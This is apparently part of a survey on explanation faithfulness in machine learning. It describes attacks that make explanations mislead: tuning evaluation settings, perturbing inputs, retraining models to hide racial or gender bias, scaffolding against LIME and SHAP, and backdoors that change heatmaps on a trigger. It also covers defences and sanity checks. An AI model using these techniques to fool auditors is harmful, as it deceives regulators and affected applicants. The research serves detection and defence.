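Shanklin and colleagues use US credit notices to show how a setting can narrow the choice. The official interpretation of the rules requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to state their grounds, and to help applicants see where they fell short or spot errors in their records.

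In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this ranks possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure implicitly scores notices for faithfulness. They examine two of the choices made in designing the procedure.

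The first is the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, which favours comparing the applicant with somebody who only just qualified. The official interpretation allows a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but it also allows one with the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference at or just above the passing score, but its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. A rule that tied the reference to the passing score would make it harder for a lender to pick one that makes an awkward feature appear irrelevant.

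The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
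| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, nothing would prompt the applicant to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed problem.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them individually can also go wrong. If the penalty of 4 applied when either of the two factors was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice support some references over others but do not settle how to treat joint effects. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, and both could defend their choice.

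### Testing scores against random explanations

Knowing which question a score addresses doesn't tell an evaluator whether it works. A test of a faithfulness score itself is called a meta-evaluation. Chan and colleagues based theirs on what they call diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the score ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the researchers built pairs in which explanation u was presumably more faithful than explanation v. They took u from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and made v by giving every word a random number. They generated 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT (a transformer) and a small convolutional network.

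Comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation above the random one 77% of the time on BERT and 76% on the convolutional network. Sufficiency did so 74% and 75% of the time. Two correlation-based scores reached between 67% and 75%, but required an average of 87 model runs per explanation instead of 5. The worst score, which only checks whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, reached 8% and 10%. These results are far below 50% because deleting one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

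Based on these results, Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But about a quarter of the time, even comprehensiveness failed to rank the real explanation above alternatives that contained no information about the model. Averages over many texts can still separate good methods from random ones, but the score for a single explanation is weak evidence.

The test also assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. Nobody knows ε, and in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments on images, several basic methods did worse than a random ranking. An ε of 4% could explain the three-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BERT. Some of the established methods also work by deleting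 words, which favours scores that do the same.

### Planted answers and trend tests

Researchers can avoid assuming that some explanation method is faithful by building a known cause of the output into the model. He, Chen and colleagues did this in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. They put a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and labelled those images with one chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the trained network assigned 99.6% of images with the square to that class and classified 95.0% of ordinary images correctly. If the square changes the predicted class, a faithful heatmap should highlight it. For explanations in words, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends Chan and colleagues' test by editing the model.

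Planted answers are an imperfect test because the model may rely on only part of the white square, and a method that finds the square may still miss subtler features. Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create images with known correct heatmaps, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

He and colleagues turned to planted answers because the usual tests failed on complex data. These tests removed the top 10% of features, pasted them onto a black image, or pasted them onto an image of another class, then measured the change in the output. They separated good methods from bad ones on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 and the more detailed Tiny ImageNet, however, all the methods scored about the same, and removing random pixels lowered the output more than removing the pixels that most methods had selected. This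 effect, which they call random dominance, also appeared in a text example, where deleting a random 20% of words lowered the output by 88%, compared with about 72% for deleting the top 20% chosen by two gradient methods.

The likely cause is that the altered inputs are off-manifold, or unlike the training data. A detector of such inputs flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, 64% of the images with pixels removed, 59% of those with pixels pasted onto another image, and almost 100% of those with pixels pasted onto black. Random dominance was milder on text and security tasks, which may be why random explanations usually lost in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

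He and colleagues propose three tests that compare trends instead of removing features:

- The evolving-model-with-backdoor test saves copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. In each copy, the tester records the probability of the planted class and how much of the square the heatmap's top 10% of pixels cover. The method's score is the correlation between the two.
- The partial-trigger test uses the finished model and reveals the square bit by bit, from 10% to 100%. The tester again correlates the probability of the planted class with the coverage.
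- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. The tester saves copies during ordinary training and checks whether the heatmap changes most when the model's error changes most, and settles down as training does.

A random heatmap should do badly on the two backdoor tests because it covers about a tenth of the square at every stage, so its coverage follows no trend.

The best methods overall were Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad-Squared, and Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image. Their average correlations, in that order, were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.75 on MNIST and 0.62, 0.71 and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. They also did best on the usual tests on MNIST, where those tests still worked. This is some evidence that the trend tests measure something relevant.

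However, a correlation ignores the size of the effect. A heatmap whose coverage of the square rose from 1% to 5% in step with the probability would get a perfect score while missing nearly all of the square. The evolving-model test doesn't check whether the highlighted features are the right ones. The trend tests can also disagree with one another. In He and colleagues' illustrations, input gradients had a correlation of 0.979 on the evolving backdoor and −0.880 on the partial trigger. He and colleagues weight the three tests equally, which brings back the problem of averaging scores that measure different things. Their results also don't settle the older disputes, since Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in their tests, did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

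### Choosing the settings to get a ranking

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that a dishonest evaluator can change which method wins by choosing among settings that are all common in the literature. They used the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, and varied how many pixels to replace at each step, whether to replace them with a blur or one of two kinds of noise, and whether to rescale the attributions first. They then searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals.

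On a dataset of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings | LRP | Input gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour input gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because the area appears to grow with the number of steps. This also affects the search for settings that most improve one method's own score. On MNIST, the search cut LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86, but some of the drop may come from using fewer steps. The changes in ranking are better evidence of manipulation, although some of the margins are small and the tables give no confidence intervals. The search was less successful on ImageNet. Input gradients stayed first under all the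 chosen settings, though their lead shrank to as little as 0.45 points, with scores of about 74.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks, so that no single combination decides the result. Lower scores are better, and three equally good methods would each score 0.33. LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and input gradients 0.41. Input gradients had come first on three of the four datasets under the customary settings, but they came last on all four in the averaged ranking. An evaluator who used the customary settings in good faith could therefore have reported a winner that most other settings did not support.

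The averaged ranking takes far more computation, and a method's rank depends on which others are in the comparison. An evaluator who decides which settings are acceptable can also still bias the result by adding ones that favour one method. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier, and suggest an open database of standardised results. Averaging is most defensible for technical details such as the kind of noise. If the settings correspond to different questions, as the choice of reference does in a credit notice, the method with the best average rank may not be the best for the question that matters to the applicant.

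## Can a model's explanations be altered without a loss of accuracy?

Wickstrøm and colleagues' dishonest evaluator changed which explanation method scored best without altering any explanation. An attacker can also alter the explanations themselves. Experiments since 2017 suggest that a buyer or regulator cannot rule out such tampering by checking that the model is accurate on held-out data (real examples kept back from training). In these experiments, the attacker either changes the model's input image or retrains the model.

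### Changing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an invisible change to the input can alter it substantially without changing the predicted class. They search for such a change δ by solving this problem:

maximise D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)), changing no pixel by more than ε and keeping the predicted class

Here φ(x) is the heatmap for the image x, and D measures how much two heatmaps differ. Depending on the choice of D, the search lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, or concentrates the attribution in a region the attacker chose.

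Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three heatmap methods (input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP) on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In their examples, changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 moved the heatmaps to parts of the picture that a person would not consider important. They found it similarly easy to alter influence functions, which explain an output by identifying the training examples that affected it most.

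A doctor might use a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. A tiny change in the scan could move the highlighted region while the model's diagnosis stayed correct, so someone who checked only the diagnoses would not notice. An attacker could make such a change, but a measurement error could have the same effect.

An attacker can even choose what the new heatmap looks like. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjust an image x′ step by step to minimise

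‖φ(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The left-hand term is small when the heatmap matches the attacker's target. The right-hand term is small when the model's outputs g for all classes stay the same, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. In one demonstration, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat from another photograph. In another, the heatmap spelled out a message that someone had manipulated it.

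Dombrowski and colleagues ran this attack on 100 photographs for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the outputs was about 0.001. They got similar results on three other network designs.

### Why a tiny change is enough

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the model's output surface. With two features, the inputs that produce a given output form a curve, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. A short step along this contour keeps the output constant. The step hardly turns the gradient where the contour is nearly straight, but can turn it a long way where the contour bends sharply.

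A function with fine ripples shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.005 sin(1000x₂)

At the input (0.5, 0), the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 5), so x₂ looks five times as important as x₁. Raising x₂ by 0.0016, to the top of the nearest ripple, and lowering x₁ by 0.005 keeps the output at 0.5 but changes the gradient to (1, 0), so x₂ appears not to matter.

For gradients scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the explanation can change between two inputs p and q with the same output:

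‖φ(p) − φ(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and d is the distance between the inputs along the contour. Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their contours consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and at a kink the curvature has no upper limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore leave the network's predictions alone but compute the explanation from a copy in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU's corner. Lowering a parameter, β, makes the curve rounder and guarantees a steadier explanation, because the curvature limit is proportional to β. Enough rounding restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many runs of the network, one for each noisy copy of the image.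 An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed heatmap directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

Smoothing makes an explanation harder to manipulate, but it also makes it a coarser description of the model. In the rippled function, averaging the gradient over a stretch several ripples wide gives about (1, 0) at both inputs. This average better shows which feature matters in general, because x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.005 either way, but it is not the true slope at the first input, which is (1, 5). Similarly, an explanation from the rounded network describes a model slightly different from the one that makes the decisions.

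### The same attack on a vision-language model

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, compares images with written descriptions. It turns the image and each description into a list of numbers, and predicts the description whose numbers are most similar to the image's. One can make a heatmap by dividing the image into patches and colouring each patch by its similarity to a chosen description.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks these heatmaps with X-Shift, which alters an image's pixels so that some patches become more similar to an unrelated description, such as "ground", while the image as a whole still matches its original description, such as "bench". The attacker needs to compute gradients through CLIP, whose weights are public, but does not alter the model.

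Babadi and Karimipour tested three versions of CLIP on three image collections. They report that the predictions stayed the same and that no description's probability changed by more than 0.004. To measure the change in the heatmap, they divided the number of patches ranked at the top both before and after the attack by the number ranked there at either time. This overlap ranged from 0.45 on ImageNet to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

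These numbers are less dramatic than the example pictures. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means about 62% of the top patches were still top patches after the attack, and an overlap of 0.87 means about 93% were.

A small change in probability is also weak evidence that the prediction stayed the same. In the same paper, a standard attack aimed at the prediction changed CLIP's answer even though no probability changed by more than 0.0014. However, X-Shift preserved the prediction in both cases where Babadi and Karimipour compared it directly with such attacks.

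Another puzzling result is that the top patches changed more when the researchers removed the part of the objective that is supposed to move the heatmap. The overlap was 0.72 without that part, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. The experiments make it likely that CLIP's heatmaps have the weakness that Ghorbani and colleagues found in image classifiers, but they don't establish how far an attacker can steer the heatmaps across a whole dataset.

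### Retraining the model

Changing the image affects one explanation at a time, but someone who controls the model can alter many at once, as Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They imagine a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model to hide it. In their demonstration on census data, LRP initially gave large attributions to race and sex. After retraining, the model had essentially the same accuracy, but its explanations no longer revealed the bias.

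The retraining starts from a finished model and minimises a sum of two terms:

classification error + λ × explanation penalty

The error term keeps the predictions correct. The penalty is large when the explanation differs from what the attacker wants, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Because the training adjusts the model's weights, the explanations also change for images that the attacker has never seen.

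Heo and colleagues use the term "passive fooling" for penalties that make a heatmap uninformative. They tried three on large ImageNet classifiers. One makes the heatmap highlight the border of every image, another suppresses the pixels that originally ranked highest, and the third pushes the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. They counted an attack on an image as successful if the heatmap met the threshold they had set for that goal. The table gives the range of success rates over three networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) when the penalty and the test used the same explanation method.

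| Attacker's goal | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | 81.8–97.3% | 26.6–87.5% |
| Suppress the top pixels | 96.0–99.9% | 53.8–96.3% |
| Move the centre of mass | 67.3–81.0% | 51.9–99.9% |

In "active fooling", the heatmap highlights a specific but wrong part of the picture. Heo and colleagues made composite pictures, each containing elephants and fire engines, then trained the networks to swap the two explanations, so that the heatmap for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine. With LRP on VGG19, this worked on about 95% of test pictures. With Grad-CAM on ResNet50, it worked on 76% for elephants and 87.5% for fire engines. On DenseNet121, it almost never met the threshold for success, although some of the heatmaps became visibly less clear.

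A cautious user might compare the heatmap with one from another method, which sometimes helps. When Heo and colleagues trained ResNet50 to displace the centre of LRP's heatmaps, Grad-CAM's heatmaps also met the threshold for displacement on 66.4% of images. When they trained it against Grad-CAM, LRP's met the threshold on only 0.8%, so comparing with LRP would have been a useful check. On VGG19, training against either method affected the other on about half of the images or more. Heo and colleagues attributed some of this transfer to the methods' shared use of gradients, but could not explain why it was often stronger in one direction.

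Altering the explanations reduced accuracy slightly. Heo and colleagues put the loss at about 2 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, where the model's first guess must be right, and about 1 point in top-5 accuracy, where the right class must be among its first five guesses. The largest losses were 3.1 points in top-1 accuracy and 1.6 points in top-5.

One objection is that the retraining may have changed what the model relies on, so the new heatmaps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for a DenseNet121 that they had trained to suppress Grad-CAM's top pixels. When they replaced pixels in the original heatmap's order, the output fell almost identically in the original and retrained models. Replacing pixels in the new heatmap's order lowered the output less than replacing them in a random order. This suggests that the retrained model still relied mainly on the old regions, although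 the usual doubts about pixel-replacement tests apply.

SmoothGrad was again harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could produce a convincing false heatmap from it only by lowering the model's top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a loss that a user would be much more likely to notice.

### Why the training data leave room for false explanations

Heo and colleagues showed that retraining can work but gave only an intuition for why. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, supply a theory. Its core fits into an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in real data. Suppose the original model simply outputs x₁, and the owner replaces it with

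f(x) = (1 − c)x₁ + c·x₂

Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case. Its owner can replace it with (1 − c)x₁ + cx₂, which gives the same output in those cases for any c. This changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1 − c, c). With c = 1 the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation gives x₂ all the credit. With c = 100 it is (−99, 100). The owner can pick the c that gives the most convenient explanation without changing the output for any real case.

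The gradient for x₁ describes how the model's output would change if x₁ changed while x₂ stayed the same. This never happens in the data, so training does not determine the gradient.

Real data sets have many such gaps. Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, because neighbouring pixels mostly change together. If the data vary in d directions within a space of D dimensions, training fixes the model's slope only in those d directions and does not constrain it in the other D − d. Anders and colleagues prove that for any model and any target explanation, another model exists that gives the same outputs on all the data and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This assumes both explanations are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, they used 30 directions,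 which would make the limit about 0.04.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find one by training, and it assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface. Anders and colleagues therefore also built manipulated models.

Their simplest case is a lender whose model discriminates against women. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, income lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score favours the applicant:

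score = 0.9·gender + 0.1·income

The lender then adds taxes as a third feature. In the invented data everybody pays 40% of their income, so 0.4·income − taxes is always zero, and adding 1,000 times this quantity changes nobody's score:

score = 0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1000·taxes

Gender makes up 90% of the total weight in the original formula and less than 0.1% in the new one. An explanation based on the new weights suggests that the lender considers only financial factors, even though every woman gets the same decision as before.

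A careful reader could still catch this. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, income contributes about +200 and taxes about −200, which sum to 0.05. Someone who grouped these related features, as Wells Fargo's credit-notice procedure does, would find that gender still counted most.

The trick also depends on the tax rule holding almost exactly. If somebody's taxes were off by 0.002, the score would move by 2, more than the 1.8 gap between a man and a woman with the same income. If records followed the rule less closely, the lender would have to use a smaller multiplier or accept some changed decisions. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified.

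Researchers trained a copy of each image network to match the original's outputs while producing a heatmap in the shape of the number 42 for every picture. The resulting heatmaps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical. A single manipulated model could produce misleading heatmaps under input gradients, gradients times pixel values, and Integrated Gradients. Accuracy fell by at most 0.94 percentage points across the three image collections.

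### Keeping only the directions in which real data vary

Anders and colleagues use the same theory to design a defence. They project the gradient used as the explanation onto the directions in which real data vary, which removes any manipulation that lies in other directions.

In the two-input example, x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall together, so the only such direction is (1, 1). Projecting either the original gradient (1, 0) or the manipulated gradient (1 − c, c) onto it gives (½, ½) for every c. The original and manipulated models now have the same explanation, so the owner gains nothing by changing c. For the lender, projection gives roughly (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for gender, income and taxes in both versions of the model, which makes the discrimination visible again.

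With this protection, however, users can no longer tell from the projected explanation which of two linked inputs the model uses. For example, (½, ½) doesn't show whether the formula contains x₁ or x₂. If x₁ were an applicant's race and x₂ a harmless feature that always went with it, the projection would give each half the credit, even for a model that used only one.

The defence also requires an estimate of the directions in which the data vary. For simple pictures, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through an image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for that, so they trained another network to learn the directions, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They consider the problem unsolved for ImageNet, where it would require a lot of computation. They also tried to train models to manipulate the projected explanations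 directly, but this worked much less well than manipulating ordinary explanations.

The conditional version of SHAP applies a similar idea. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to handle an absent feature. The interventional version replaces it with a reference value regardless of the other features, while the conditional version takes the model's average output over real cases that share the values still present. The two agree only if the features are independent of each other. Because the conditional version uses realistic inputs, it splits the credit evenly between two features that are always equal, much as the projection does. But it requires estimating how every combination of features relates to the rest, which is difficult when there are many features.

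### A harmless rule for artificial queries

The owner of a biased model can hide it from LIME and the interventional version of SHAP by using a harmless model to answer the artificial queries these methods generate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues call this scaffolding in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). The owner needs only a detector that can tell real inputs from artificial ones, not gradients or knowledge of a particular query.

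A hypothetical lender shows how well this can work against SHAP. The lender has nine financial figures for each applicant, plus their gender. The nine figures fit together in a real record, but not when they are mixed from two people's records. The lender refuses every woman whose figures fit together. When the figures don't fit together, it ignores gender and refuses anyone with a low income.

Suppose the lender refuses a woman with a low income, and the reference is an approved man with a high income. SHAP switches the ten features from his values to hers in every possible order. Gender affects the output only if it is switched first, while the other nine features still have his values, or last, when they all have hers. In any other position, the record mixes his values with hers for those nine features, and the model ignores gender. Gender therefore affects the output in a fifth of the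 orders, which gives it an attribution of 0.2. Income gets about 0.98, and the other features get slightly negative values. Without the scaffolding, gender would get 1, since the lender refuses all women and nobody else.

The disguise works less well with fewer features. If the lender held only income and taxes besides gender, gender would come first or last in two thirds of the orders, and it would tie with income at ⅔ each. The attack therefore works only if most of the explainer's queries use inputs that the model can recognise as artificial.

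Slack and colleagues tested scaffolding on several real datasets, including COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They built classifiers that were extremely racist on real cases, yet LIME and SHAP produced innocuous-looking explanations for them. For COMPAS, they counted how often each feature ranked in an explainer's top three (*SHLIME* (2025) reprints the results). This is a sensible measure because someone given only a few reasons won't learn about the feature ranked fourth.

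The scaffold exists to make biased decisions, so its owner wants to preserve them. If the detector mistakes a real applicant for an artificial query, that person gets the harmless model's decision. A more accurate detector therefore both hides the bias better and makes the model more consistently biased.

### Heatmaps that change on command

Scaffolding hides a model's bias in its explanations of every input. With a backdoor, an attacker can change the explanations of only chosen inputs. In He and colleagues' experiments, the white square that triggered the backdoor controlled only the predicted class. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) train a model so that such a trigger also controls the heatmap.

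Noppel and colleagues use three variants of the attack. In the simplest, the trigger changes the heatmap but not the prediction. In a "red herring" attack, the trigger changes the prediction and also draws the heatmap away from the trigger, so that an analyst who investigates the odd result examines the wrong part of the input. In "full disguise", the trigger changes the prediction, but the heatmap still matches the original model's. They report that full disguise also defeats tools that search for backdoors by examining explanations.

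The explanation that best serves an attacker depends on the task. For example, a malware scanner for phone apps might have a backdoor that makes it label a malicious app "harmless". The original explanation would list the app's malicious features next to that verdict, so a red herring that points to harmless features is more convincing.

On CIFAR-10, Noppel and colleagues trained a network to label any picture with the trigger as a car. The network did so for 99.6% to 100% of the test pictures that showed something else. It also closely matched the attacker's chosen heatmap when that was one fixed pattern, such as a square or a blurry random texture, with a mean squared error below 0.1. Reversing each picture's own heatmap was harder and left an error above 1, presumably because the network had to learn a different target for every picture.

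On pictures without the trigger, the network's accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original level. On pictures with the trigger, the simplest variant was supposed to keep predictions correct, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to between 81.6% and 89.3%. To notice this drop, a tester would have to know what the trigger looked like and add it to the test pictures.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle the matter

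If the attacker alters only the input, the model is unchanged, so testing it cannot reveal the attack. The table covers attacks that alter the model itself, and compares test accuracy before and after manipulation in the image experiments. For Noppel and colleagues, it covers the red-herring attacks, with accuracy measured on images without the trigger.

| Experiment | Original accuracy | After manipulation |
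|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, VGG19 on ImageNet | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% |
| Heo and colleagues, ResNet50 on ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% |
| Heo and colleagues, DenseNet121 on ImageNet | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% |
| Anders and colleagues, MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% |
| Anders and colleagues, FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% |
| Anders and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% |
| Noppel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 91.0–92.0% |

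Most of the manipulated models are slightly less accurate than the originals, but a regulator or customer usually has no original to compare them with. Even the least accurate manipulated ResNet50, at 73.0%, is more accurate than an unmanipulated VGG19. A loss of a point or two also has many innocent causes, such as a less careful training run.

More test data would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't solve the problem. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, and the attacker has trained the manipulated model to agree with the original on data from that source. In the two-input example, the two models give the same output on every real case. Their accuracy, their error rates for men and women, and any other statistic that depends only on those outputs are therefore the same on any test set of real cases, however large. The owner can still make the two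 models' gradients differ by any amount.

A tester also cannot measure accuracy on artificial inputs. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the right answer, and nobody knows the right credit decision for an applicant whose taxes contradict her income, or the right label for a photograph that is mostly grey squares. A tester can check whether the altered model agrees with the original on such inputs, but only with access to the original.

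Held-out data can sometimes reveal the bias that an explanation conceals. The lender in Anders and colleagues' paper gives women lower scores than men with the same income, and comparing its decisions for real applicants would show this regardless of the explanations. The comparison requires men and women whose records are otherwise alike. If gender was perfectly correlated with another feature, no such pairs would exist, and the decisions could not show which feature the lender was using.

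## Can people see that an explanation is false?

Accuracy tests check only a model's outputs, but a person can also look at the explanation itself. People would immediately reject some manipulated heatmaps, such as one that shows the number 42, or a band around the border of the picture, as the reason a classifier recognised a dog. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) say in *Deceptive AI Explanations* that many of the false explanations in earlier work on manipulated networks are easy to recognise.

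An attacker who wants to be believed would choose a false explanation that looks plausible. For example, if a lender's model relies on gender but the explanation lists income instead, nothing in the explanation looks wrong, because lenders are expected to use income.

Readers compare an explanation with their own idea of a good reason, so they can notice only departures from that idea. They may also reject true explanations, such as one showing that the classifier recognises ships by the water. A heatmap that highlights the corner of a scan could also be correct if the model relies on a label printed there. An odd explanation is worth investigating because either the explanation or the model is flawed, but a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that both are sound.

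### Replacing the weights with random ones

A heatmap can look right for reasons unrelated to the model, even if nobody has tampered with it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights, which store everything it has learned, with random ones. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be describing anything the network learned.

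"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. It tested a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by Guided Backprop's, failed because their heatmaps showed no change however much of the network was random.

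For Integrated Gradients and gradients times pixel values, the result depends on whether the heatmap includes the signs of the attributions. In the heatmap for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the strength of the highlights still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. With signs included, the correlation with the original heatmap dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

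In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising, and on new images it was no better than chance. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a 0. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could also mistake this network's heatmaps from Integrated Gradients or from gradients times pixel values for legitimate ones.

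### Why a heatmap of edges looks right for any model

A false heatmap can look convincing partly because some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. In the digit pictures, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. The heatmap therefore shows the digit's shape even if the gradient is pure noise.

Gradients can also trace edges without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single convolutional layer. In a one-dimensional version, which is easy to calculate, the input is a row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right. At each pixel, a unit adds the brightness of the two neighbours, subtracts three times the pixel's own brightness, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs.

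Where the brightness is constant, every unit gets a negative result (1 − 3 + 1 = −1 on the left, 5 − 15 + 5 = −5 on the right) and outputs zero. Small changes to the pixels leave these outputs at zero, so these units add nothing to the gradient. Only the unit at the last dark pixel gets a positive result (1 − 3 + 5 = 3), so the gradient is 1, −3 and 1 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else.

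If we reverse the signs of the weights, the gradient becomes 1 along the constant stretches and 2, −2 and 2 around the edge. The edge stands out in both cases, although nobody trained either set of weights to find edges. Units in a uniform area are all on or all off, and that pattern breaks at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

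A map of an image's edges usually looks like the object, because edges outline objects. A viewer who knows the picture shows a bird sees the bird's outline in the heatmap and takes it as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a good heatmap of a trained network and a meaningless heatmap of a random one may both cover that object, so their similarity doesn't prove the first one wrong. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, Guided Backprop and input gradients passed equally well. Both highlighted the right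 object, and their heatmaps differed from those of a random network.

A method that passes the test can still be manipulated. Grad-CAM passes, but Heo and colleagues retrained networks to make its heatmaps misleading. Because this manipulation is stored in the weights, randomising them would presumably erase it and change the heatmap, so Grad-CAM would still pass. The test can show that a method's explanations don't depend on the model, but it can't show whether a particular model's explanations are misleading.

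### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The same problem affects methods that examine a network's internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about 50 of them.

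Researchers have since reported plausible findings from random networks with several kinds of method:

- feature attributions, as in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues
- probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activity
- sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time
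- causal analyses, which alter the activity to find the components responsible for a behaviour.

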